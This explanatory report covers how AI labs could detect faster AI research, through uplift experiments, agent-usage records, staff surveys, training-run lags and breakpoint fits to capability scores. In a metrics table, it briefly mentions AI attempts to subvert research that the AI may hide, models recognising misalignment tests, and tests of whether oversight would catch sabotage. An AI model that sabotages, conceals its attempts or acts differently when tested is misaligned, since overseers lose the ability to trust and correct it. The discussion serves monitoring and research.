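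METR published a pilot of that last idea on 30 November. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants received one of two Anthropic models at random, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) as much as possible. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

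This design avoids several of the earlier problems. Everyone has AI, so people have less reason to refuse to take part. The time limit means nobody has to wait for a slow control group to finish. Everyone does the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. If that halves the spread from 1 to 0.5, detecting a twofold speed-up takes about eight people per group instead of 33. The experiment also compares an older model directly with a newer one, which is closer to what a lab watching for acceleration wants to know.

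However, the pilot covers a single task with a clear score, and today's models are especially good at tasks like that. A 1.8-fold gain in making one script faster may not carry over to choosing research directions or interpreting a confusing result. The pilot also does not show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a broader version for each new model. Engineers would use the latest AI to do 50 tasks that take about an hour each with its help, and the organisers would compare their times with estimates of how long the tasks would take without AI. One example is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which the post estimates would have taken a programmer 80 hours in 2022. Each round would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times that in a specialised field such as AI research.

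Nobody would have to do the 80 hours of work by hand, which would remove the longest delay. The estimates could be badly wrong, but if the tasks stay the same, those errors cancel when one model is compared with the next. Even with a spread of 1, 50 tasks per model would be enough to detect a speed-up of about 1.8 times between two models. The tasks would have to stay hard enough, though, because once AI finishes one in a few minutes, most of the recorded time is spent by a person reading the instructions and checking the result.

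METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 used evidence that is quicker to gather than the results of controlled experiments. Lorica lists internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 staff, but no controlled experiment.

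## What surveys and usage records show at once

A lab can find out within days how much its staff use AI, because the computers that run AI agents log what the agents do. A staff survey takes perhaps a week. Neither method requires a control group or a finished model. But the lab learns only how much work AI is doing, or how useful staff think it is, and still has to work out what that means for the pace of progress.

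### Agent hours, spending and success rates

OpenAI published its figures for mid-August 2026 on 6 September, about three weeks later. Its 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work per day of human work come to about 25 hours, equivalent to one agent running around the clock for every person at work. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, had made only modest use of agents at the start of the year but was now using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Because use varies this much, the total can rise steeply when a few people start running large teams of agents, even if most of their colleagues work much as before.

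Researchers were also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter in August was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over that period, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with agents.

Counts of hours or experiments don't distinguish useful work from wasted work, so OpenAI has an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI groups these tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July, but a person still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The success rates cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier can establish, which probably leaves out much of the open-ended work.

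Usage records can show a change within a week. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models' use rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers had moved most of the chips to other experiments, so anyone watching only the Astra figures would have wrongly thought that research had slowed sharply.

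### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic's index of the work Claude does with only high-level supervision is available nearly as quickly. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the August figure of 26% on 17 September, less than three weeks after the month ended. Anthropic published it alongside measures of how well people oversee the agents' actions and how the company divides its computing power.

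The rise from 1% in March to 26% is large, but it would not speed up research much by itself. If the percentages are shares of the time the work would take people, and the work Claude leads takes them no time, staff have to do 74% of the work instead of 99%, so they finish it about a third faster. Claude's help with the other 74%, which the index does not count, may matter more.

By the same arithmetic, small changes in the index would matter far more once the share is high. If the share rose from 90% to 95%, the index would move only five points, but people would have half as much left to do and could get through everything twice as fast.

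In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem, in which AI automates nearly everything but one human activity, such as setting the direction of research, still limits progress. The lab would then measure a lot of automation and no acceleration. If AI later took over that last activity, progress could speed up dramatically while the measured level of automation barely changed.

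A lab could guard against this by testing AI on the activity it will most likely master last. Anthropic looked for moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

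Anthropic can repeat this test as soon as it has a new model. But the test uses only 129 moments, so each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Anthropic also chose moments when the person had done badly, so a score above 50% does not mean Claude has better judgement than its researchers. And since Claude is the judge, a new version of the judge could change the scores even if the models being compared stayed the same.

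### Fourteen metrics, from fastest to slowest

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They rate how easy each would be to collect, but not how soon it would reflect a change. The timings below are rough estimates based on how a lab would gather the data.

| Metric | When it would move | Ease of collection | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time, from tracking software | Days | Moderate | Company priorities change too |
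| How compute is split between training, experiments and AI use | Days | Moderate to high | Efficiency gains and market demand alter the split |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Days after an attempt | Low to moderate | AI may hide its attempts |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | At the next such decision | Low to moderate | Staff may understate it |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Weeks | High | Opinions may not match output |
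| What AI may do without human approval | When the lab changes its rules | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the rules |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Weeks to months | Low to moderate | Some defects surface late |
| Compute as a share of research spending | About a quarter | High | Chip prices and bigger training runs also raise it |
| AI scores on research tasks | With each new model | High | Tests saturate and leave out messy work |
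| Tests for misaligned behaviour | With each new model | High | Models may recognise a test |
| Tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage | With each new model | Low to moderate | The test setting differs from real work |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Months | Moderate | Participants differ in skill |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Months to a year | Moderate to high | Hiring also depends on funding |
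| Compute needed for a given level of performance | About a year | Moderate to high | Bigger training runs can also improve it |

Four of these measure how well people control AI rather than how fast research is going: subversion attempts, defects, misaligned behaviour and the sabotage tests. They could become urgent during an acceleration, but a lab couldn't use them to detect one.

Scores on research tasks can give the earliest warning. A lab has to wait for a new model to get new scores, but it can run the tests before its staff have used the model much. It is hard to know how much real research a given score corresponds to.

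Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the other metrics record automation only after it has happened, but those records can still come early enough to warn of faster progress. A lab that logs its researchers' time could see people switching from writing code to supervising agents months before the switch improves a model.

Some of the metrics are more useful in combination. Computing power takes a bigger share of a lab's budget when the lab starts a larger training run or when its staff start using more agents. The lab could tell which had happened from the breakdown of how it uses its chips.

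Only the lab can read most of these measures quickly. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases", and Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor its metrics, with about the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

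### More work, but of what value?

Code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic too, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the maximum speedup of a process when only part of it gets faster. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can do at most twice as much, even though the log would show an enormous increase in code.

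The logs also include work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic cites them as work that would not otherwise have happened. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog dismissed measures based on the share of work done by AI because AI changes which work a company does.

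Striking cases like this one also reach the public more often than failures do. In a July note on measuring the ability of research agents, METR (2026) warned that this bias makes it hard to generalise from reports of AI's contributions.

### What staff say about their own productivity

Surveys avoid some of these problems, because respondents can consider whether the extra work was worth doing. But respondents may misjudge, as the developers in METR's first experiment did when they wrongly thought AI had sped them up. Chan and colleagues add that staff may overrate a tool because it is new, and later underrate it because they have come to expect more. They may also forget to count a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

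Redwood Research strongly criticized Anthropic's March 2026 survey, in which the median answer was four times the output. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift for the same staff and model was about 1.55, and believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the matter would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. It also complained that there was almost no public information about how Anthropic had run the survey. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

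"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research distinguishes three that staff might have in mind:

- *Faster people.* AI is as useful as having everyone do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast.
- *More people.* AI is as useful as having four times as many staff. This is worth much less, because a large team has to coordinate and some work has to happen in order.
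- *The same work without AI.* Last week's work would have taken four times as long by hand, whatever it was worth.

In June, Anthropic explained that the answers were about the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway. That should exclude work like the 800 fixes, but it is still unclear whether staff were thinking of faster colleagues or more colleagues.

A lab can learn more from a survey by repeating it with the same question. If staff always overstate their uplift by the same factor, the relative change between rounds is still correct. Two rounds of 130 people would be enough to detect a 1.4-fold rise if the answers vary as much as the task times in the earlier calculation (a spread of 1 on the logarithmic scale). The lab should then worry mainly about whether people interpret the question the same way each time.

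The evidence remains ambiguous even with access to confidential records. METR saw non-public evidence inside Anthropic and reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

### From lines of code to uplift

Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.8 from an eightfold increase in code, using a calculation meant to avoid the problem of bottlenecks. The result depends very little on how well extra code can substitute for other research work, because the amount of code researchers choose to write already reflects how useful they find it.

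Suppose they used to spend half their time coding. If code is a poor substitute for other work, with an elasticity of 0.5, Kwa's equations imply that they now code about 23 times as fast and spend only 17% of their time on it. They spend the freed time on other work, and the uplift is 2.7. If code is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 2, they code only about 4.8 times as fast but spend 83% of their time on it, and the uplift is 2.9.

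The calculation even rules out the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which each piece of code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Under that bottleneck, researchers who left the coding to AI and spent all their time on the other work could at most double both, so they would have no reason to write eight times as much code.

All this assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. Kwa admits both assumptions are doubtful. Coding with AI can be fun, for instance, so people may do more of it than is useful. Nate Rush, a researcher on METR's developer experiments, objected to an earlier draft, arguing that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and that about half of the code might have very little value. The real increase would then be closer to 2.5-fold than 8-fold, and the same formula would give an uplift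 of only 1.6. Rush also thought Kwa was concluding too much from a single metric.

Kwa's best reply is that wordiness probably explains little of the recent rise in Anthropic's code per person, which was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models do not seem much wordier than the older ones. If the proportion of worthless code also stayed the same, uplift rose 1.8-fold in two quarters, whatever its absolute level. But that proportion may well have grown, because as AI writes code faster, people have time to read a smaller share of it and are more likely to miss bloat.

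### From uplift to pace

Even an exact figure for uplift would leave the last conversion to do. Redwood Research's version of the rule that Kwa borrowed also covers training runs:

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × uplift^0.55 + 1/3

Two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms, which researchers can find sooner if they work faster, and the other third comes from larger training runs, which they do not speed up. An uplift of 4 makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

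Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 5.3 under this rule. Kwa's figure of 3.5 is lower only because it leaves out training runs.

The uplift needed to double the pace depends heavily on the exponent. It is 3.7 at an exponent of 0.7 and 21 at 0.3, and Redwood Research considers both exponents somewhat plausible too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has its own model of AI progress, in which doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 8, according to Redwood Research.

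Anthropic's claim that a doubling would take ten times the uplift it observed looks less strange given that range. If the observed uplift was 4, as in the survey, a doubling would take an uplift of 40, implying an exponent of about 0.25, just below the lowest that Redwood Research finds plausible. With an exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. If Anthropic instead believed the real uplift was about 1.5, a doubling would take an uplift of 15, which is within the range. Redwood Research urged the company to say what it had meant.

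Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backward, asking how large the uplift must be if Anthropic's pace really has doubled. She works at METR but had no part in its assessment of the company. Growth in computing power for training has not sped up, so compute multipliers must be arriving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding compute multipliers, the uplift must be the square of that, between 4 and 9.

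Sustaining the acceleration takes more uplift than starting it, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further advance then takes more work. Hiring and new chips made up for this at the old pace, but they are not growing any faster, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra guesses that keeping up the doubled pace takes an uplift of about 10, though she calls this very uncertain.

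If Cotra is right, the same survey result means different things at different times. If a lab's staff reported a steady uplift of 10 for a year, the lab's progress would probably have slowed over that time.

Cotra notes that her figure fits surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift at about 12. This is weak support, because her estimate is loose enough that many other answers would have fitted it equally well, and the March survey result may have been far too high.

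Applying Redwood Research's rule to the various estimates of uplift at Anthropic gives these figures for the overall pace, as a multiple of what it would be without AI:

| Uplift at Anthropic | Pace if exponent is 0.3 | Pace if 0.55 | Pace if 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess, April 2026) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 (Kwa's calculation, second quarter of 2026) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
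| 4 (Anthropic's survey, March 2026) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 (informal staff reports, autumn 2026) | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

The top three rows describe the same company within a few months of each other. Depending on the row and the exponent, AI had either hardly affected the pace of progress or already doubled it.

By autumn the reported uplift was much higher, and even the lowest exponent implies a clear acceleration, though its size is still very uncertain. If staff were overstating their uplift as much as Redwood Research thought they had in March, the real uplift was about 4.7, and the possible pace ranges from 1.4 to 4.1. METR's assessment, which also drew on a year of model scores, produced a somewhat narrower range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval for the overall pace as roughly 1.3 to 3.

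The pace of research may change while a lab waits for that narrower estimate. Quick measures are too imprecise to show that a lab has crossed a threshold such as a doubled pace, but a sharp rise in several of them is a good reason to investigate more closely without waiting for the next model.

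## The lag before research results appear in models

The invented lab doubled its research speed on 1 February 2027 and saw its first unusual model score 164 days later. Most of that time went into pretraining, the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. The lab settles most of the design before the run starts, so researchers who finish an idea a day late may have to save it for the next model.

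### From a small test to a release

Suppose a researcher at the lab thinks of a better way to select training data on the day research speed doubles. She first tries it on models small enough to train in hours or days. If it works, she tests it on a larger model, because some gains disappear as models grow. The team then combines it with other new ideas, which may interfere with one another, and starts the main training run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, describes large runs as tricky to monitor, with staff relying on rules of thumb and intervening during training. After the run, the model goes through further training and internal tests before it is eventually released.

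| Step | Days | Ends on | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tests | 14 | 15 February | Assumed |
| Larger test | 21 | 8 March | Assumed |
| Inclusion in the next main run | 10 | 18 March | Assumed |
| Main run | 90 | 16 June | Published estimates |
| Further training | 21 | 7 July | Assumed |
| Internal evaluation | 8 | 15 July | Assumed |
| Release | 45 | 29 August | Loosely based on a published estimate |

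The best data are on the main training run. In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues say that runs can take three months or more, citing work by Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that training runs for notable models of all kinds have lengthened by 20% a year since 2010. One vision model that year trained in a single day.

The gap between the end of training and the release is less certain. In a study of how long AI chips stay in use, Epoch AI notes that this gap often lasts weeks or months. A lab's own staff can use the model during that time, but the figure doesn't show how soon they start. None of these figures covers the small tests, the further training or the internal evaluation, so the table's durations for those steps are guesses. Chan and colleagues say that direct evidence is lacking on how much slow steps like these hold back AI research.

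The wait for a place in a main run can be much longer than ten days. If the lab starts a run every 90 days and the new idea is ready on 19 March, just after one has started, the idea has to wait for the run that starts on 16 June. Its score then arrives on 13 October instead of 15 July.

The first model to benefit also reflects only part of the speedup. Suppose the lab has a backlog of ideas and finishes them twice as fast from 1 February. The run that starts on 18 March includes everything finished since the previous run started on 18 December. That is 45 days of work at the old speed and 45 at the new speed, equivalent to 135 days at the old speed. The model therefore gains 1.5 times the usual amount from research, although research is going twice as fast. The October model is the first to show the full doubling.

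### How long a training run can usefully get

For the largest language models, Epoch AI found faster growth in training time, by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this to stop, because a lab that wants the best possible model by a certain date can either start training now or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. An extra month adds proportionally less to a run that is already long, but a month of waiting improves the starting point by about the same percentage every time. The two gains balance when:

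longest worthwhile run, in years = 1 / (ln a + ln h)

Here a is the factor by which algorithms improve in a year, and h is the factor by which chips at the same price improve in a year. Epoch AI's central estimates are 3 and 1.35, which give a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend since 2020 continues, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

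The formula also implies that faster research should make runs shorter. If algorithms improved twice as fast, by a factor of 9 a year, the longest worthwhile run would be 4.8 months. At ten times the pace, it would be about one month. An acceleration would shorten the wait for the next score only if the lab planned its runs around the new pace. A lab that had not noticed the change might start an eight-month run and find that a model begun months later was better.

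Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer and labs don't add chips faster to make up for it, compute will grow more slowly, and model scores could rise at the usual rate even if research has sped up.

### Improvements that skip the main run

Some research results can be put to use much sooner. Chan and colleagues point out that a lab can use better software in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years to design and manufacture. If engineers halve the computing power needed to run a model, the lab can run twice as many copies that day on the same chips.

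Running more copies of an existing model is the fastest way for AI research to speed itself up. A capability index would not show this speedup, because each copy scores the same as before. The lab would have to look at its usage records, which would show a jump in the amount of agent work.

Further training takes longer but still doesn't require a new main run. At the invented lab, an improvement to reinforcement learning would need the small and larger tests, 21 days of further training and eight days of evaluation. In total, this would take 64 days instead of 164. One of the two models the lab tested between July and October could be an improved version of the July model.

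Labs can also improve the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions and decides when to call it. Ord estimates that a loop in which AI designs better scaffolds could take seconds, compared with months for better pretraining and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. But he expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might improve somewhat, but the underlying model stays the same.

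A lab can also get an earlier reading by measuring the model's log-perplexity, or loss, during the main run, without waiting for further training or benchmark tests. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The invented lab would have the final figure on 16 June, 29 days before the first test scores, and could compare interim figures with its forecast before then.

OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, after a breakpoint in February 2026.

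This does not show that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast, because a much larger training run lowers the loss even if researchers have discovered nothing new. There is also no agreed way to convert a fall in loss into months of progress. Still, a change that large would justify an immediate investigation inside the lab. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published their analysis on 24 November, about nine months after the breakpoint.

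### Why the time between rounds matters

Ord models progress as a series of rounds through the feedback loop, each lasting one generation time. He writes A_n for the AI's capability after n rounds and T_n for the length of round n. Each round adds an amount that depends on the capability already reached:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

The doubling time during a round combines how long the round took with how much it added:

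doubling time = T_n / log₂(A_n / A_(n−1))

Two labs can have the same falling doubling times for different reasons. At one lab, every round takes six months, but the first multiplies capability by 2, the second by 4 and the third by 16. At the other, every round multiplies capability by 2, but the rounds take six months, three months and six weeks. At both labs, the doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half.

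The second lab's acceleration would be much easier to detect. That lab gets three new models in ten and a half months, and the next is due about three weeks later. The first lab gets a new model only every six months, however fast progress becomes, and its 16-fold gain appears in a single model. If its staff looked only at finished models, they would have no new evidence during the six months before that model.

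Ord proves that progress can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the gains add up to an unlimited total and the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite one. Rounds of 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, halving each time, add up to 12 months even if they continue forever. Rounds of 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, where the nth round takes 6/n months, also keep getting shorter, but their total grows without limit. If the rounds shrink fast enough, it is sufficient for each one to add the same amount of capability.

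Ord doubts that the rounds could keep shrinking this way forever, since each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum time. The 19-month limit in the earlier growth model comes from an equation that feeds every gain back into research instantly, so the limit would not apply if rounds had a minimum length.

He suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These reports would also help with detection. A lab can calculate the length of its rounds from their dates, without a benchmark, and a steady fall would show that the loop was getting faster before anyone knew how much the extra rounds were adding. But the reports would not reveal an acceleration like the first lab's.

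### Measuring saved computing power at small scale

Researchers can estimate an idea's value before using it in a full-sized model. They train one small model with the old method and another with the new one, then compare how much computing power each needs to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 100 units and the new one 80, the new method's compute multiplier is 1.25.

Independent multipliers multiply together, so three ideas worth 1.25 each would together cut the computing power needed by nearly half. Cotra describes a lab's overall capability as the product of its compute multipliers and its training compute. A lab that kept a running product of its multipliers could measure research progress without waiting for its next main run to finish.

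In principle, this could be very quick. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, a typical month's ideas together improve them by a factor of about 1.10, or about 1.20 if research doubles in speed. If the tests take five weeks, the hypothetical lab might have its first full month of unusual results in early April, more than three months before the first model score.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public version of this, in which participants compete to train a small language model to a set level of performance in the least time. In a note published in April 2026, METR sorted the contributions by whether people or agents made them, and discussed what such contests can reveal about faster AI research. However, the contest is open to anyone and uses a tiny model, so it is at best an indirect guide to what a frontier lab's staff are achieving.

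The main difficulty is that a multiplier can change with model size. Suppose an idea has a multiplier of 1.5 in a small test and 1.2 in a test with 100 times the computing power. If the multiplier shrinks by the same proportion again, it will be 0.96 in a main run 100 times larger still. The idea would then make the model slightly worse, but a lab that had added the 1.5 to its running total would have counted it as progress.

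A lab that tests a new method only on small models could also badly underestimate its benefit at larger scales. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small ones with little. They add that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and may find better ways to do so.

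Running more experiments can also make research appear to accelerate when it hasn't. If agents test 1,000 useless ideas and the measurement error is typically 2%, the best result will look like a gain of about 6.5% by luck alone. If they test ten times as many ideas the next month, the best result will look better still. A lab is most likely to mistake this for an acceleration when AI lets it run many more experiments. It can avoid most of the error by repeating the winning tests and counting only the second result.

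Small pretraining tests also leave out much of what happens after pretraining. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates of the returns to AI research omit further training and better scaffolds. If a lab moved its best researchers to reinforcement learning, its pretraining multipliers might grow more slowly while its models improved faster than ever.

For these reasons, a lab should treat its running total as a forecast and check it against each finished model. If the model reaches the loss that the multipliers predicted, the lab can place more trust in the next few months of multipliers. Labs do make such forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, the material Anthropic showed METR included predictions for a future model, along with measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning.

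### Released and unreleased models

People outside a lab usually see only the models it releases. At the invented lab, this means they see the first unusual score on 29 August instead of 15 July. The evidence can also look different to them, because labs don't release every model they train.

In spring 2026, the public evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic came mostly from one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because the model was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the same possibility, citing leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Later models might then improve more slowly as training compute returned to its trend.

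The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, seemed to fit that explanation. Anthropic calculated that it scored about 1 point above the company's old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's most capable model, so its score was weak evidence of how fast the company's best models were improving.

METR's autumn assessment, which found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, included scores from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz argues that the public models' scores alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores keep rising faster than the old trend. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from a factor of about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9.

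A combination of the two explanations is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well. If the old rate was about 15 points a year, a jump alone implies about 15 points in the following year, the combination about 25, and METR's trend about 29. In either of the last two cases, Anthropic's progress has sped up and stayed faster.

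The unreleased models may also add less evidence than the same number of independent models would. Two of them have the same dates as public models and scores that differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay thinks each pair comes from the same pretrained model. If so, the two unreleased models provide evidence about further training but are not separate tests of whether pretraining has sped up.

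The blogger nostalgebraist argues in a short post that Anthropic's change of pace in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index, even without data from unreleased models. OpenAI's models showed a similar change in mid-to-late 2024, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled, around the time the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. nostalgebraist suggests that the later change may be the same advance reaching Anthropic's models about a year later.

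If that is right, part of the apparent speedup in Anthropic's research comes from an older discovery that took a long time to reach its models. Public scores can't distinguish this delay from faster research, because either would make scores rise more steeply. Records of when each advance entered a main training run, and how much computing power it saved, would help to tell the two apart, but only Anthropic has them.

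The scores of released models are also a poor measure of the AI currently doing the research. Cotra notes that the Anthropic staff who reported a 12-fold uplift were using internal models. By the time outsiders can test those models, the lab may already have used them for months to build their successors.

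## How many model scores it takes to see a change of pace

The invented lab got its first unusual score on 15 July 2027, and its analysts then waited 92 days for two more. One high score is only weak evidence that the pace has changed. If it has, later scores will rise faster than before, and analysts need several of them to measure how much faster.

### How analysts fit a breakpoint

An index first has to turn many test results into one number per model. Epoch AI and Anthropic both do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty on the same scale. In its usual form:

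expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The parameter *a* sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should get half the marks. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the results.

A model far above a test's difficulty gets nearly full marks whatever its exact ability, so easy tests measure that ability poorly. In April 2026, most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's September 2026 data give 90% intervals of about 1.4 points either way for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and about 3.2 points for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The newest score matters most for detection, but it tends to have a wide margin of error. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index switched to a new statistical model in November 2026, partly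 to estimate that margin better.

The analyst then keeps only the models that beat every earlier one, and fits two lines that meet at the breakpoint T:

score = starting score + old slope × t + extra slope × max(0, t − T)

The last term is zero until T, so the slope after T is the old slope plus the extra slope. For each possible T, a computer finds the lines with the smallest sum of squared distances from the scores. It then picks the T with the smallest sum. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for T on 17 record scores.

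A line with a bend always fits the scores at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the pace changed. Analysts therefore use criteria that penalise each extra parameter. In Epoch AI's data, adding a bend reduced the typical distance between score and line from about 3.7 points to 2.8. After the penalty, the evidence favoured the bend by 13.5 to 1 under one common criterion and by 5.7 to 1 under a stricter one.

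Epoch AI left out breaks near either end of the data, where one or two scores would determine a whole line. That is sensible for studying history, but it keeps the method from finding a break from the past few months, which is the kind a lab most needs to know about.

### The bend of April 2024

Epoch AI's best breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a factor of 1.85, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the factor and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The date is uncertain largely because only two models, GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, set records in the two years before the break.

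The finding came out about 20 or 21 months after the break. The analysis includes models from as late as December 2025, and Epoch AI (2026) mentioned the result in its annual impact report on 16 January.

Nobody could have made this measurement for most of that time, because Epoch AI introduced the index only in October 2025. Epoch AI then needed at most about three months to find the bend and publish the result.

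Even an analyst who had the index from the start would not have had a fairly strong case for a change of pace until June 2025, more than a year after the bend. By December 2024, o1 was about 7 points above the old line, or nearly a year of progress at the old rate. But GPT-3.5 had been more than 6 points above the same line in 2022, and no lasting change of pace followed. The case became stronger when the next three record scores, between spring and June 2025, were also well above the line.

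### Other metrics and other shapes

Progress can also speed up without a sharp bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (16 April 2026) compared eight possible shapes for the trend. The first three were a single straight line, a line with a possible breakpoint, and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. The other five were curves that steepen smoothly, including a hyperbola that, like the growth model described earlier, reaches infinity at a fixed date.

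To choose between them, Epoch AI fitted each shape to the data up to a certain date and used the fit to predict scores for the next six months. It then added the next score and repeated the test. A lab watching its own pace is in a similar position, because it also has to judge the trend without seeing what comes next.

Epoch AI ran the comparison on four metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Sign of acceleration |
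|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results on many benchmarks combined | Strong |
| METR's time horizon | How long a task takes people, for tasks a model completes half the time | Strong |
| Combined maths index | Results on several mathematics benchmarks | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Writing machine-learning code in five attempts, without outside tools | None |

On the first three metrics, the pair of separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But for each metric, several of the steepening curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Two years after the bend, it was still unclear from the scores whether progress had stepped up once to a faster, steady pace or was continuing to accelerate.

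On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like these, which allow few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace. If the result is right, the acceleration was narrower than it appears from the index. The three metrics that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where labs can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers automatically.

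Epoch AI also checked that frequent releases alone had not produced the acceleration. A lab that releases twice as many models, each improving half as much on the last, creates more data points without making faster progress. Epoch AI removed this effect by filling in a value for every day between releases, and its main conclusions stayed the same.

### Three scores, four or six

How long would a lab take to notice if its pace doubled today? Suppose its index has been rising by 15.5 points a year and now rises by 31. A new best model appears every two months, and each score has noise of 2 points, meaning it is typically about that far from the true trend line.

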